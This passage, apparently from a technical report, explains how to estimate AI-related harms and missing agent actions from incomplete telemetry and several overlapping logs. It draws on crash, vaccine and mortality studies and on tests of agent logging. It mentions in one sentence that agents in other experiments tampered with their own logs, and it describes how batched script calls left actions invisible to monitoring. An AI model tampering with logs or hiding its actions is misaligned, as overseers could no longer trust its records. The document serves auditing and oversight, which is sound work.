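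Investigators can estimate both error rates by carefully rechecking some of the matches. Račinskij simulated this for a population of 1,000, rechecking 10% or 20% of one list. Correcting for the estimated error rates removed nearly all the bias, which had been as high as 4.5%. But standard errors were still roughly two to five times as large as with perfect matching, because the recheck covered only a small sample. Investigators with only 200 events would do better to recheck them all.

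An identifier that both lists share avoids most of these errors. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, took complete logs of an AI agent's work, deleted lines at random, and estimated the number of actions from the lines left in three logs. When he matched lines by an exact identifier, his 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When he matched them by what the action did, the intervals contained the true number 89% of the time for office tasks and 40% for infrastructure tasks, and nothing in the output showed that these estimates were wrong. Different actions looked alike more often in the infrastructure tasks.

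### Duplicates, dates and incomplete records

Duplicates in telemetry inflate the estimated total. If 150 of the 1,150 real frauds were repeats, there would be 1,000 distinct ones and the estimated total would be about 4,350. Agarwal and colleagues count one case for each combination of item and type of harm, no matter how many reports describe it. In Theodoro's tests, when 5% of the lines in all three logs were duplicated, the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 9%, even with exact identifiers.

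Both lists should also date each event by when the AI use occurred, not when someone recorded the harm. The developer may flag a March fraud in April, and the victim may report it in June. Agarwal and colleagues insist on the same rule for appeals, because a reversal recorded this month may concern a removal from last year. Telemetry should also have the same amount of time to catch each event, for example 90 days. The developer should make a fixed copy of its records before it sees the outside sample. Otherwise, the investigators' questions could prompt it to flag a fraud, which would then count as captured.

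Some records contain too little information to match. Suppose the developer has deleted the text of 150 of its 1,150 real frauds and kept only the flags. The investigators might then find 40 matches in their sample of 200 instead of 46. The estimated total would be 1,150 × 200 ÷ 40 = 5,750, which is too high. The census formula in the National Academies' *Coverage Measurement in the 2010 Census* avoids this problem by using only correct records with enough detail to match, which here gives 1,000 × 200 ÷ 40 = 5,000. This assumes that the incomplete records would have matched as often as the others. The capture rate is then 1,150 out of 5,000, or 23%, although only 20% of the sample had a match.

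### Matching private records

A bank and an AI developer may be unable to share customers' names and chat logs with each other. Both could instead send their records to a trusted third party, which would match them and report only m and n. If both scrambled email addresses or phone numbers in the same way, the third party could compare them without reading them, but it would miss a fraudster who used one address for the chatbot and another to contact the victim.

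*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) proposes a way to estimate a total from two lists without deciding which individual records match. The method uses a statistical model of how often details agree in matching and non-matching pairs of records, so someone would probably still have to compare the private records.

If matching requires consent, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Stamatis and colleagues audited conversations only from users who had opted into research, and they warn that such users may differ from others in distress, trust and engagement. Investigators can calculate how much refusals could change the capture rate. Suppose 140 of the 200 victims agree and telemetry had flagged 32 of their cases, or 23%. The rate for all 200 would be 16% if telemetry had flagged none of the other 60 cases, and 46% if it had flagged all of them.

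### Testing the estimate by hiding known events

Researchers can test a method for finding missing events by hiding some known ones and checking whether it recovers the right number. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, using Colorado records in which 3.8% of crashes are labelled as involving wildlife. They trained a model to recognise wildlife crashes from other details, such as the hour. They then relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the known wildlife crashes as ordinary ones and compared the model's estimate with the reduced count. With half hidden, the true gap was 1.91 percentage points of all crashes and the estimated gap was 1.89. With three quarters hidden, the true gap was 2.86 points and the estimate was 2.84.

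Their method uses a model's scores instead of matching, but a developer could run a similar test on matched records. It would remove the flags from a random half of its 1,150 real frauds and repeat the search for the bank's 200 cases. The matches should fall from 46 to about 23 and the capture rate from 23% to about 11.5%, while the estimated total should stay near 5,000. If the rate stayed at 23%, the search would probably be counting logged conversations that nobody had flagged. Chance alone could put the number of matches anywhere from about 16 to 30, so the developer should repeat the test many times with different halves.

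A method can pass this test and still be badly wrong. In the example where victims mostly reported blatant frauds, the investigators found 89 matches and estimated 2,600 frauds when there were 5,000. If they hid a random half of the flags, they would find about 44 matches and still estimate about 2,600. The method would pass because hiding flags at random doesn't change the mix of blatant and subtle cases, whereas the frauds that telemetry misses are mostly subtle.

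Bello and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their audit assumes that reporting failures are spread roughly evenly, and they describe the test as a demonstration of the mechanism, not a measurement of how many crashes Colorado misses. The 3.8% they treated as the true rate is only the recorded rate. They also cite Montana, where road crews counted 60,858 carcasses in a decade when the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions. They suggest checking their method against independent carcass counts.

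The method also failed to transfer between states. A model trained on the other three states estimated the share of wildlife crashes in Illinois at practically zero, when the recorded share was 5.3%. A developer would likewise have to test its method separately on each product.

### How many verified events are enough

For a capture rate with a given margin of error at 95% confidence, the number of ground-truth events needed is roughly

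**n = 4 × capture rate × (1 − capture rate) ÷ margin²**

If the capture rate is 23%, estimating it with a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 280 events. An investigator who has no estimate of the rate can plan for the worst case, a rate of 50%, which requires 400 events.

A margin of error in percentage points is a poor target for estimating the total, because five points either side of a 5% capture rate runs from zero to 10%. The precision of the total depends mainly on the number of matches, m. For a margin of about 20% on the total, m has to be about 100 × (1 − capture rate), and n has to be about m divided by the capture rate.

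| Capture rate | Events needed for ±5 percentage points | Events needed for ±20% on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 |
| 23% | 280 | 335 |
| 5% | 76 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 16 | 9,900 |

These figures assume a simple random sample and perfect matching, so they are minimums. The formulas are also unreliable when there are very few events. For example, Stamatis and colleagues' AI judge caught all 6 cases in their blind review, a capture rate of 100% with a 95% range of 54% to 100%. Having very few matches can also bias the estimated total. Doerfler and colleagues simulated 50 cases among 1,000 people and sampled a tenth of them, which would leave about two matches on average. Chapman's version gave an average estimate of 46 cases.

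When investigators sample from logs, they can read far fewer conversations if they add the known cases to the scaled-up misses. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 harm events and software has flagged 600 of them. Estimating the total to within 20% from m and n alone takes about 67 harm events, and investigators would have to read about 67,000 randomly sampled conversations to find that many. Under the variance formula that Lyles and colleagues give for the combined method, about 38,000 conversations would be enough.

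## Applying the capture rate to harms outside the sample

Suppose bank investigators find that telemetry flagged 23% of their verified frauds, and the developer wants to apply that rate to frauds at other banks, or to other kinds of harm. The 23% is an average over easy and hard cases to flag. It carries over if telemetry flags each kind of case as often outside the sample as inside it, and if the sample contains the kinds in the same proportions as the wider population. The proportions matter unless telemetry flags every kind equally often.

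The estimate is most likely to be wrong because the capture rate varies with severity, product, language and user group. Victims are more likely to complain about large losses than small ones. A developer may keep full logs for its own app and none for a business customer. A classifier trained mostly on English may miss a request in Bengali that it would catch in English, and children may be less likely than adults to report a bad reply. These differences distort the estimate when they also affect which events reach the sample, as they often do. For example, a sample drawn from court cases will contain mostly large losses.

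### When the sample is mostly severe

Suppose a model is involved in 10,000 harm events in a year, 1,000 of them severe and 9,000 mild. Telemetry captures 60% of the severe events and 5% of the mild ones. Investigators collect 200 verified events from court files, and 90% of these are severe.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded in telemetry | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
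| True capture rate | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Events in the sample | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sample events that telemetry recorded | 108 | 1 | 109 |

The investigators measure a capture rate of 109 ÷ 200, or 54.5%. Dividing the 1,050 recorded events by 54.5% gives a total of about 1,900, less than a fifth of the real number, 10,000. The 95% range, about 1,700 to 2,200, is also far too low. A sample of 1,000 events with the same mix would narrow the range but wouldn't correct the estimate. A sample made up entirely of mild events would overestimate the total at 21,000.

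The same error is easy to reproduce with real data. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* reports that a Swedish hospital and its clinic treated 767 people injured on public roads in 2013, and that the police recorded 232 of them. The police recorded 61% of the injured car occupants but only 8% of the cyclists. An analyst who checked only car occupants would divide 232 by 0.61 and estimate 380 casualties, about half of the 767 treated.

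### How far capture varies in vaccine and crash records

A gap between 60% and 5% is not extreme. VAERS, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, collects reports of health problems after vaccination from doctors, manufacturers and the public. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, compared VAERS with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which finds cases in the electronic health records of several healthcare organisations. They divided VAERS reports per million doses by Datalink cases per million doses, without matching patients between the two systems.

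The Datalink recorded 9 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after 1,480,135 doses of the 2009 swine flu vaccine, or 6.08 per million doses. VAERS received 86 reports from 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a sensitivity of 22% for VAERS. Sensitivity estimates for the syndrome ranged from 12% to 64% across three vaccines, and those for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, ranged from 13% to 76% across seven.

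Severity made a much larger difference. VAERS captured about 25% of anaphylaxis cases after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but an older study cited by Miller and colleagues estimated that it captured less than 1% of rashes after the same vaccine. At those rates, 100 reports of anaphylaxis would imply about 400 cases, and 100 reports of a rash would imply more than 10,000.

Capture rates also seem to vary by user group. After the swine flu vaccine, an estimated 55% of Guillain-Barré cases were reported among men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, compared with 15% among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain its higher rate. But the two estimates rest on five and eight reports, and both use the same Datalink rate as the denominator, so if one group developed the syndrome more often, that would look like a difference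 in reporting.

Many of these estimates rest on very few cases. The 64% estimate rests on a single Datalink case, and allowing for chance in that count, the true figure could be as low as about 12%. Multiplying the Datalink's anaphylaxis rates by its doses shows that six of the seven anaphylaxis estimates rest on two to five cases. The estimates also depend on how reports are counted. For one pneumonia vaccine, the estimate was 13% or 27%, depending on which of two VAERS reviews supplied the reports. The contrast between anaphylaxis and rashes is more secure, because even after allowing for chance in the Datalink case counts, the capture rate for anaphylaxis would be at least about 9%.

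Police records of road injuries vary just as widely. *Road crash casualties in France* (Amoros, Martin and Laumon, 2005) linked police files to a registry of patients from 150 health facilities in the Rhône, the county around Lyon. From 1997 to 2001, at least one of the two sources recorded 59,714 non-fatal casualties, and the police recorded 37.7% of them. This overstates the capture rate because the denominator omits casualties that both sources missed. Of the 51,614 people in the registry, the police had recorded 14,398, or 28%. If the two sources were independent, the true total would be over 80,000.

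The French police were much less likely to record slight injuries than severe ones. They also missed many crashes that involved only one road user. A motorcyclist who crashed alone was about a third as likely to be in police files as one whose crash involved another road user. The difference was much smaller for car occupants.

The Hyderabad figure that Rafe and Das cite, 2.3% of outpatient injuries reported to the police, comes from a survey of 10,459 people aged 5 to 49, who recalled the previous 12 months. Among people admitted to hospital, the share was 17.2%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 31%. The researchers also studied 781 consecutive crash casualties at the emergency departments of five hospitals, where 24.6% of the non-fatal cases and 98.1% of the deaths had been reported. Using the non-fatal emergency-department rate to estimate total outpatient injuries from police reports would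 therefore give a figure about ten times too low. These figures measure whether somebody told the police, so the share that reached the official statistics could be lower.

The same pattern appears in richer countries. According to *Understanding traffic crash under reporting*, Danish police recorded 97% of road deaths, 48% of injuries to car occupants and 10% of injuries to cyclists. Road Safety GB's *Serious road injuries ‘massively’ underreported, European report finds* reports that Dutch police recorded about 65% of people seriously injured in collisions with a motor vehicle, but only about 12% of those seriously injured when no motor vehicle was involved.

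A capture rate for events can also be wrong for the people harmed in them. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, studied records of 25,712 deaths in 1,562 incidents from 2014 to 2025. They estimate that small incidents had a little over a 60% chance of entering the records and large ones about 75%, so the records hold 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths. Dividing the recorded deaths by their central estimate of the capture rate for incidents would give about 40,900 deaths, but they estimate 35,521. A developer would make the same mistake if it applied its capture rate for fraud campaigns to the number of victims.

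### Estimating each stratum separately

The remedy is to measure the capture rate within each stratum, divide that stratum's confirmed events by its own rate, and add up the results:

**total = sum over strata of (confirmed events in the stratum ÷ capture rate in the stratum)**

In the example, 600 ÷ 0.60 gives 1,000 severe events and 450 ÷ 0.05 gives 9,000 mild ones, for the correct total of 10,000. This works even if 90% of the events in the sample are severe, because the calculation no longer depends on the sample's mix of severe and mild events.

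Averaging the two capture rates before dividing gives the wrong total, even with weights taken from telemetry. Of the 1,050 recorded events, 57% are severe, and weighting the rates by this mix gives an average of 36% and a total of about 2,900. The correct weights are each stratum's share of all harm events, which is unknown until each stratum's recorded count is divided by its own rate.

Amoros, Martin and colleagues (2008) applied this approach to the whole of France in *Actual incidences of road casualties, and their injury severity*. They used the Rhône data to calculate how much the police undercounted, then corrected the national police data, adjusting for characteristics that affect whether police record a casualty. For 2004, they estimated 400,200 injuries, compared with 108,727 in the police data. From 1996 to 2004, their estimates averaged 3.4 times the police count for all injuries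 and 2.2 times for serious injuries. Applying the serious-injury ratio to all the injuries police recorded in 2004 would have given only about 239,000.

The adjustment allows for a different mix of crashes in the rest of France, but not for police in the Rhône being unusually diligent or lax with the same kind of crash. Borrowing a rate from one place had the same weakness at the traffic station on State Road 9.

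Both sources also have to define the strata the same way. Belgian police recorded 3,270 people as seriously injured in 2023, according to ETSC's *Hospital data reveals four times more serious road injuries than police records* (2026). Hospitals admitted 14,343 crash victims that year, and 3,348 of them had injuries rated serious on a medical scale. The police count equals 23% of the number admitted and 98% of the number rated serious, but neither percentage is a capture rate unless police and hospitals define "serious" the same way.

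Wrong severity labels distort the estimate badly when capture rates differ this much. If 30 of the 600 severe events in the telemetry were labeled mild, the estimate would be 950 severe and 9,600 mild events, or 10,550 in all. Each of the 30 would count as 20 events instead of fewer than two. False alarms are multiplied by the same factors, so precision also needs to be measured separately in each stratum.

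Dividing the data further soon leaves too few events in each stratum. Three levels each of severity, product, language and user group make 81 combinations, and a sample of 200 would average two or three events in each. A statistical model can instead estimate the effect of each feature across the whole sample, as Amoros and colleagues did with injury severity, type of road user, type of road and police force. The simplest models assume that a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are, but this can be false. In the French data, having a crash with no other party involved reduced motorcyclists' chance of a police record far more than it reduced car occupants' chance.

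### Strata with few or no verified events

In the court sample, telemetry had recorded 1 of the 20 mild events. That happens to match the true rate of 5%, but the 95% range is about 1% to 24%, so the number of mild events could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 50,000. There was also a 36% chance that telemetry would have recorded none of the 20, and the formula would then have required dividing by zero. The best solution is to verify more mild events, though estimating that stratum's total to within 20% takes about 1,900 of them. If that isn't possible, investigators can pool strata, give bounds or decline to estimate.

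Pooling, or using one rate for several strata, requires a reason to think their rates are similar. Rafe and Das needed to know how many pregnancies their keyword search of Texas crash reports had missed in each of nine years. Their check of the unflagged reports produced only about five candidates a year, so they used one miss rate for all nine years, reasoning that it depends on how officers write and not on the year. A statistical test found no sign that the years differed (p = 0.59), and calculating a separate rate for each year changed the estimate only from 148 missed crashes to 142. With so few candidates, however, the test could have detected only large differences.

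A developer could make a similar case for pooling two languages if its classifier caught planted test events equally often in both. That result would support using one rate for the flagging stage, but not for earlier stages.

Partial pooling pulls a small stratum's rate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder the less data the stratum has. Rafe and Das did this with county rates. Suppose telemetry caught 2 of 4 verified events in Portuguese, and 20% of events overall. If the overall rate is given the weight of 16 extra events, the estimate for Portuguese is (2 + 0.2 × 16) ÷ (4 + 16), or 26%. That weight should be smaller the more the rate varies between strata that have plenty of data. The estimate for an unusual stratum will still be too close to the overall rate.

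A bound needs weaker assumptions than an estimate. If telemetry had recorded none of the 20 mild events, the capture rate would probably be below 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, so the 450 recorded events would imply a total of at least 3,000, with no upper limit. If the developer had no verified mild events, it could say only that the total was at least 450, or at least 750 if it assumed that telemetry catches mild events no more often than severe ones.

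To check their AI model, Rafe and Das calculated an upper bound on the crashes involving pregnancy that it had missed. Human readers had found no pregnancies in the unflagged reports they checked, which implied that the model had missed at most about 133 such crashes statewide among reports where it was at all uncertain, compared with an estimated total of 5,467.

Sometimes it is better to give no estimate. The Texas file on people in crashes contained no passengers, so Rafe and Das published a rate for pregnant drivers and only a count for passengers. Miller and colleagues likewise left out reactions for which they had no independent rate. In the worked example, a developer could report an estimated 1,000 severe events and, separately, 450 recorded mild events with an unknown capture rate. A combined total of 1,450 would hide that only the severe count has been corrected.

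### Harm that neither source can see

Estimating by stratum can correct for harm that is scarce in the sample, but not for harm that is absent from it. Suppose that, besides the 10,000 events, another 5,000 people lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice and never connected the loss with the chatbot. No classifier flagged the conversations and no victim complained. The calculation would still give 10,000 events and a capture rate of 10.5%, although the true figures would be 15,000 and 7%. Putting these losses in their own stratum wouldn't help, because the stratum would contain no recorded or verified events, and its estimate would be zero whatever the correction factor.

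The medical and traffic comparisons miss cases in the same way. The Datalink counts only reactions for which someone sought medical care, and a cyclist who falls and goes home may appear in neither police nor hospital files. Researchers who study disease surveillance distinguish patients who never seek care from patients whose doctors don't report them. Hospital records can reveal only the second group.

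A known difference such as severity can also be the wrong thing to correct for. In the Texas data, the driver's injury was the strongest predictor of whether a report mentioned her pregnancy, and the odds of a mention were about 22 times as high for an injured driver as for an uninjured one. But in a US study that Rafe and Das cite, the pregnant woman had no serious injury in 82.9% of the crashes that killed a fetus. A sample drawn from trauma wards would contain few of these women, and adjusting for the mother's injuries could not account for those it left out.

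Zens and Sigman acknowledge that their method depends on assumptions no one can test, because they concern incidents missing from every list. If a boat sinks without survivors or witnesses, their sources may have nothing to report.

Finding harm of this kind requires data that don't depend on anyone noticing it, such as the birth statistics in the Texas study. For chatbots, researchers could compare debts or hospital admissions between users and otherwise similar non-users. If the two groups were in fact similar, an excess among users could be evidence of harm that no victim had traced to a chatbot. The comparison would give investigators a total but wouldn't identify individual events to look up in telemetry.

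## Estimating missing events from several incomplete logs

An AI agent that issues refunds, edits files and sends emails leaves records in several logs, and each log may lose some of them when a program crashes or a connection drops. None of these logs is complete enough to serve as a reference for checking the others. But if they fail in different ways, we can use the overlap between them to estimate roughly how many actions are missing from all of them.

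### Using a counter where there is one

Estimation is unnecessary if one trusted component numbers each action in sequence before it goes ahead. If the last number is 320, the agent took 320 actions, and if 300 records survive, 20 are missing. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) sets out an internet standard for numbering messages in ordinary system logs and detecting missing ones.

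Many agent logs have a different protection, called a hash chain. Each record includes a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint, so altering an old record breaks the links after it. But a chain that loses its newest records still passes the check, because the remaining links are intact. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a customer $450 just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain passes the check but contains no record of the refund. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals, so its recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event does.

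Shaw tested a system that saves each decision about what an agent may do before sending it to the agent, and sends no decision if the save fails. Over 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, the system handled 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the record. To check that the test could detect losses, Shaw also ran a weakened version in which the database confirmed each save before writing it to disk. That version lost seven decisions over five runs, even though every hash chain still verified.

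The guarantee limits how quickly agents can get decisions. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get a median of about 58 a second before delays became long. The record also lists decisions rather than actions, so a count of entries would overstate what the agents did. It includes 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client had stopped waiting and another 287 requests that got no answer.

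A counter also misses any action that doesn't pass through it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that an auditor can confirm "every external action is logged" only by comparing the log with an independent record kept at a point every such action must pass through, such as the gateway that carries all of a firm's outgoing email. Even that comparison can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

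### Estimating from two logs

Suppose no counter covers everything, but an agent's actions leave marks in two places. One is telemetry. The other is the system's final state, meaning the files, orders and sent emails that exist when the work is over. Telemetry misses whatever happened while a connection was down, and the final state misses anything the agent later overwrote or undid. Investigators find 12 actions only in the final state, 120 only in telemetry and 180 in both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate then gives

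**actions in neither = 12 × 120 ÷ 180 = 8**

so there were 320 actions in all. The final state shows 180 of the 300 actions in telemetry, or 60%, and the estimate assumes that it also shows 60% of those that telemetry missed. The 12 it shows are then 60% of 20, which leaves 8 in neither log.

If the final state showed only 40% of the actions telemetry missed, the 12 would imply 30 missed actions, including 18 in neither log, and a total of 330. The three counts would be the same with either total, so investigators can't use them to determine which total is right.

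Investigators can at least report how much the estimate would change if being in one log affected an action's odds of being in the other. The odds ratio is the factor by which presence in one log multiplies those odds, and a ratio of 1 means no connection. In this example, the number of actions in neither log is 8 times the odds ratio. An investigator who thinks the ratio lies between 1 and 1.5 can report 8 to 12 missing actions.

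### Letting some logs depend on each other

With three logs, there are eight possible combinations in which an action can appear, from "in all three" to "in none", and investigators can count the actions in every combination except "in none". A log-linear model expresses each of the eight counts as a product of factors: one for the overall number of actions, one for each log to reflect how much it records, and one for each pair of logs that tend to record the same actions. It is called log-linear because multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms. If two telemetry logs tend to go down together, the model can include a factor for that pair, so that their heavy overlap is not taken as evidence that little is missing.

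A full model would also have a factor for all three logs together. It would then have eight unknowns but only seven counts (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024, *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*), so the analyst has to make an assumption, usually that there is no three-way factor. This means that the connection between logs 1 and 2, measured as an odds ratio, is as strong among the actions that log 3 missed as among those it recorded (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021, *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*). Nobody can test this, because calculating the odds ratio for the actions that log 3 missed requires the number of actions in no log. With only two logs, the corresponding assumption is that they are independent.

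The choice of assumption can change the estimate far more than chance does. Hjort (2026), in *Counting the uncounted: How many were killed in Guatemala, 1978–1995?*, used three organisations' lists, which together name 47,803 people. Treating the lists as independent gives an estimate of 138,576 deaths. A model that allows two departures from independence fits the seven counts much better and gives 127,314, with a 95% interval of 124,341 to 130,415.

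That interval looks precise, but it holds only if the model is right. Hjort placed his two adjustments where they improved the fit most. The textbook approach is to allow all three pairs of lists to depend on each other and leave out only the three-way factor. The same seven counts then imply

**people on no list = 393 × 15,955 × 19,663 × 6,317 ÷ (3,943 × 634 × 898) ≈ 347,000**

which makes the total about 395,000, three times Hjort's figure. (The four numbers on top are the people on all three lists and on each list alone, and the three below are those on exactly two.) This model reproduces the seven counts perfectly, as it has enough factors to match any seven counts. That doesn't make 395,000 believable, but it does show that a good fit to the recorded deaths is poor evidence about the unrecorded ones.

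Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues found a similar gap in records of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, where four lists name 4,400 people. Leaving out the four-way factor gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, while assuming instead that two of the interview projects were independent gives 9,691. They prefer the lower figure because they can defend its assumption. Neither project tried to include or avoid the other's witnesses, and both covered similar areas. They advise analysts who can't defend any assumption to publish no estimate.

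Dulce Rubio and Kennedy propose a weaker requirement. Two logs need to be independent only among the actions that all the other logs missed, after allowing for known differences between actions. This helps when there are many logs, but it is still an assumption about actions that nobody has fully observed.

*Leveraging Relational Evidence* (2025) calls log-linear models inadequate when one source refers cases to another, and warns that several plausible models can then give widely different totals. A developer would have this problem if its security team built an incident list from alerts in the gateway log. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) covers a related case, in which an entry on one list prevents a person from later appearing on the others, such as a death register in a count of stroke patients.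 In the paper's simulations, ignoring this effect biased the estimated total. A list of banned accounts would have the same effect, because a banned account generates no more records.

### Testing the method on AI agents' logs

Theodoro ran five studies of whether overlapping logs can recover the number of actions an AI agent took. He pre-registered the method and pass mark for each study before running it. To pass, the method's 95% interval had to contain the true number of actions at least 90% of the time.

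In the first four studies, a live agent worked through queues of tickets about customers and orders, or about computer infrastructure. Three logs recorded its work: the agent's own trace, the log of a gateway its calls passed through, and a comparison of the system before and after the shift. All three were complete, and Theodoro deleted records to simulate losses.

The first study passed with a 94% success rate on its pre-registered set of random deletions, but averaged only 89% over 30 new sets. The second study used the infrastructure tickets and failed, at 30%. Both studies matched records by what an action did, and Theodoro traced the failures to this matching method. In the third study, he gave the agent a tool that could run a script of actions in one call. The agent ran 86% of its actions through the tool, none of the logs listed those actions individually, and the success rate was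 76%. The fourth study tested a second AI model, which ran 97% of its actions through the tool, and the success rate fell to 20%.

The fifth study tested the estimator on records that were actually lost. Two programs on a test rig replayed recorded agent sessions, one through a gateway and the other directly, with no shared numbering. A service at the far end kept the true count, which the estimator never saw. Each action could leave up to three records: one from the program that made the call, one in the receiving server's access log, and one in the final state. Separate programs, called relays, forwarded the records for the two telemetry logs. In the main test, a script killed both relays at a random moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run took about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions, of which an average of 6.8% appeared in no log.

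For this study, Theodoro used a simple model that treats the two telemetry logs as one list, because they may lose the same records. It compares that list with the final state, as in the worked example above. He also widened the interval to allow for an outage that removes many records at once.

The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. The typical estimate was off by about 4 actions, compared with 14 for a method that counted gaps in the numbering of surviving records. The comparison was uneven because the gap-counting method did not use the final state. Theodoro had predicted that his own method would miss the pass mark.

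Most of the estimates' accuracy came from the final state. When he used only the overlap between the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average. An outage removed the same actions from both logs, so the surviving records overlapped heavily and made the logs look nearly complete.

### How far the 97% can be trusted

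Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, such as calls that went out late. The method passed the pre-registered test on the remaining 277 runs. But he had also promised to report the result with every excluded run counted as a failure. Counted that way, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, or about 90%, with a 95% range of 86% to 93%, which is not enough to show that it meets the 90% standard.

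The exclusions don't appear to have biased the result. According to the laptop's power log, most of the excluded runs happened near a time when the machine went to sleep or while its battery was low, and no run was excluded for a fault that the simulated outage could have caused. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left full records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those. Adding these 20 runs would bring the result to 288 out of 300, but Theodoro calculated this after seeing the results, so it can't replace the registered calculation.

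Overlap between runs is a harder problem. Each run replayed 24 sessions from a pool of 72, so many runs shared sessions, and the 277 runs are weaker evidence than 277 independent ones would be. Theodoro calculates that the result would still pass if the overlap made it up to about four times as variable as it would be with independent runs. His best estimate is about three times, but seven times is also consistent with the data.

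The layout of the test also favoured the method's main assumption, that actions lost from both telemetry logs are as likely as the rest to be visible in the final state. Over all 277 runs, 59.6% of the lost actions and 60.4% of the others were visible. Within a session, however, later work overwrites earlier work, so only 44% of the actions in the first fifth were visible, compared with 81% in the last fifth. These differences mostly cancelled out because the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some of them early and others late. If all the sessions had started together and the outage had wiped out exactly the first fifth of each, the estimate would have been about 0.3 actions too low for every action lost. Losing the last fifth instead would have made it about 0.4 too high.

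The test used one rig with one pattern of failure, and it replayed old sessions, so no agent could react when a reply failed to arrive. Theodoro set the mix of tasks so that about two fifths of actions left no trace in the final state, and he picked the estimator after a pilot on the same rig. He is the sole author and works on a commercial AI gateway, although the study did not use that product and he has published the code and data. An AI assistant wrote the code and text under his direction. Nothing in the live test removed or altered records on purpose, though agents in other experiments have tampered with their own logs.

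### The six conditions

Theodoro derives six conditions from the five studies for relying on the estimate. Each percentage below is the share of tests in which the 95% interval contained the true number.

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. This is the reason for estimating at all, so it has no failure of its own.
2. Investigators can match records exactly across logs. Matching by what an action did caused the failures in the first two studies, and exact identifiers removed them.
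3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a batch of actions as a unit. When no log listed the actions inside a script, the rates were 76% and 20% for the two AI models. When the logs did list them but lost whole scripts at once, the rates ranged from 34% to 61%.
4. One log is of a different kind from the others. Without the final state, the live test succeeded in 10 runs out of 277.
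5. That different log shows the actions the others lost as often as it shows the rest. When Theodoro made losses a tenth more likely for actions that the final state can't show, the rate fell to 65%. At a fifth more likely, it was 19%.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks. With 12 consecutive actions lost together, an ordinary interval gave 56%, and a wider one restored 95%.

The fifth and sixth results come from simulations that Theodoro ran outside his registered plans, so they are good evidence that the method can fail in these ways but weaker evidence of how often it fails.

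An auditor can't tell from the estimate alone that a condition has failed. In the simulation with a fifth more loss, the program still printed a total and a 95% interval. The interval was barely wider than usual, and it missed the true total four times out of five. In the scripting tool study, the intervals were about eight times as wide with the tool as without it, but an auditor with only one set of logs would have nothing to compare them with. The program also reported missing actions almost every time, whether or not a whole route was invisible to it, so finding some missing actions doesn't mean it has found them all. Theodoro therefore wants engineers to check the conditions by examining how the system is built: which programs start actions, which routes those actions can take, and what the logs could lose together.

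Some of these failures would also make a counter unreliable. Theodoro compared the three-log estimate with a gateway counter whose numbers are stored only in the records themselves, so losing a record also loses its number. The number of records lost after the last surviving one has to be estimated, because the counter's final number is unknown.

| How the logs lost records | Counter's success rate | Three-log estimate's success rate |
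|---|---|---|
| One at a time, at random | 94% | 95% |
| A fifth more often for actions that the final state can't show | 95% | 25% |
| In blocks of 12 actions | 0% | 57% |
| At a rate that all three logs shared in each session | 48% | 19% |
| At random, with 5% of actions bypassing the gateway | 0.2% | 93% |

(The 25% and 57% differ slightly from the figures in the list because they come from different random deletions.) The counter is the better method when it records every action and log entries are lost independently of one another. Its intervals were also about a third narrower. If even one action in twenty bypasses the counter, the overlap between logs is more reliable. Neither method handles a bad session that degrades every log at once.

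### Counting harm instead of actions

Theodoro counted tool calls that changed something or sent data out. A computer can recognise these without knowing their purpose, and his test service did so perfectly. An email that defrauds a pensioner is counted the same way as one that confirms an appointment. To count harmful actions, somebody has to judge each record, and the capture-recapture formulas assume that those judgements are correct. Doerfler and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or false negatives in identifying their cancer patients.

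Reviewers' errors of judgement especially distort the estimate if they depend on which log holds the record. Suppose 20 harmful actions appear only in the final state, 100 only in telemetry and 180 in both. If reviewers recognise all of them as harmful, the estimate is about 11 harmful actions in neither log. But the final state may show a changed file without the instruction that led to it, so reviewers may recognise only 10 of the 20. The estimate then falls to about 6, and the total also omits the 10 recorded actions that reviewers missed.

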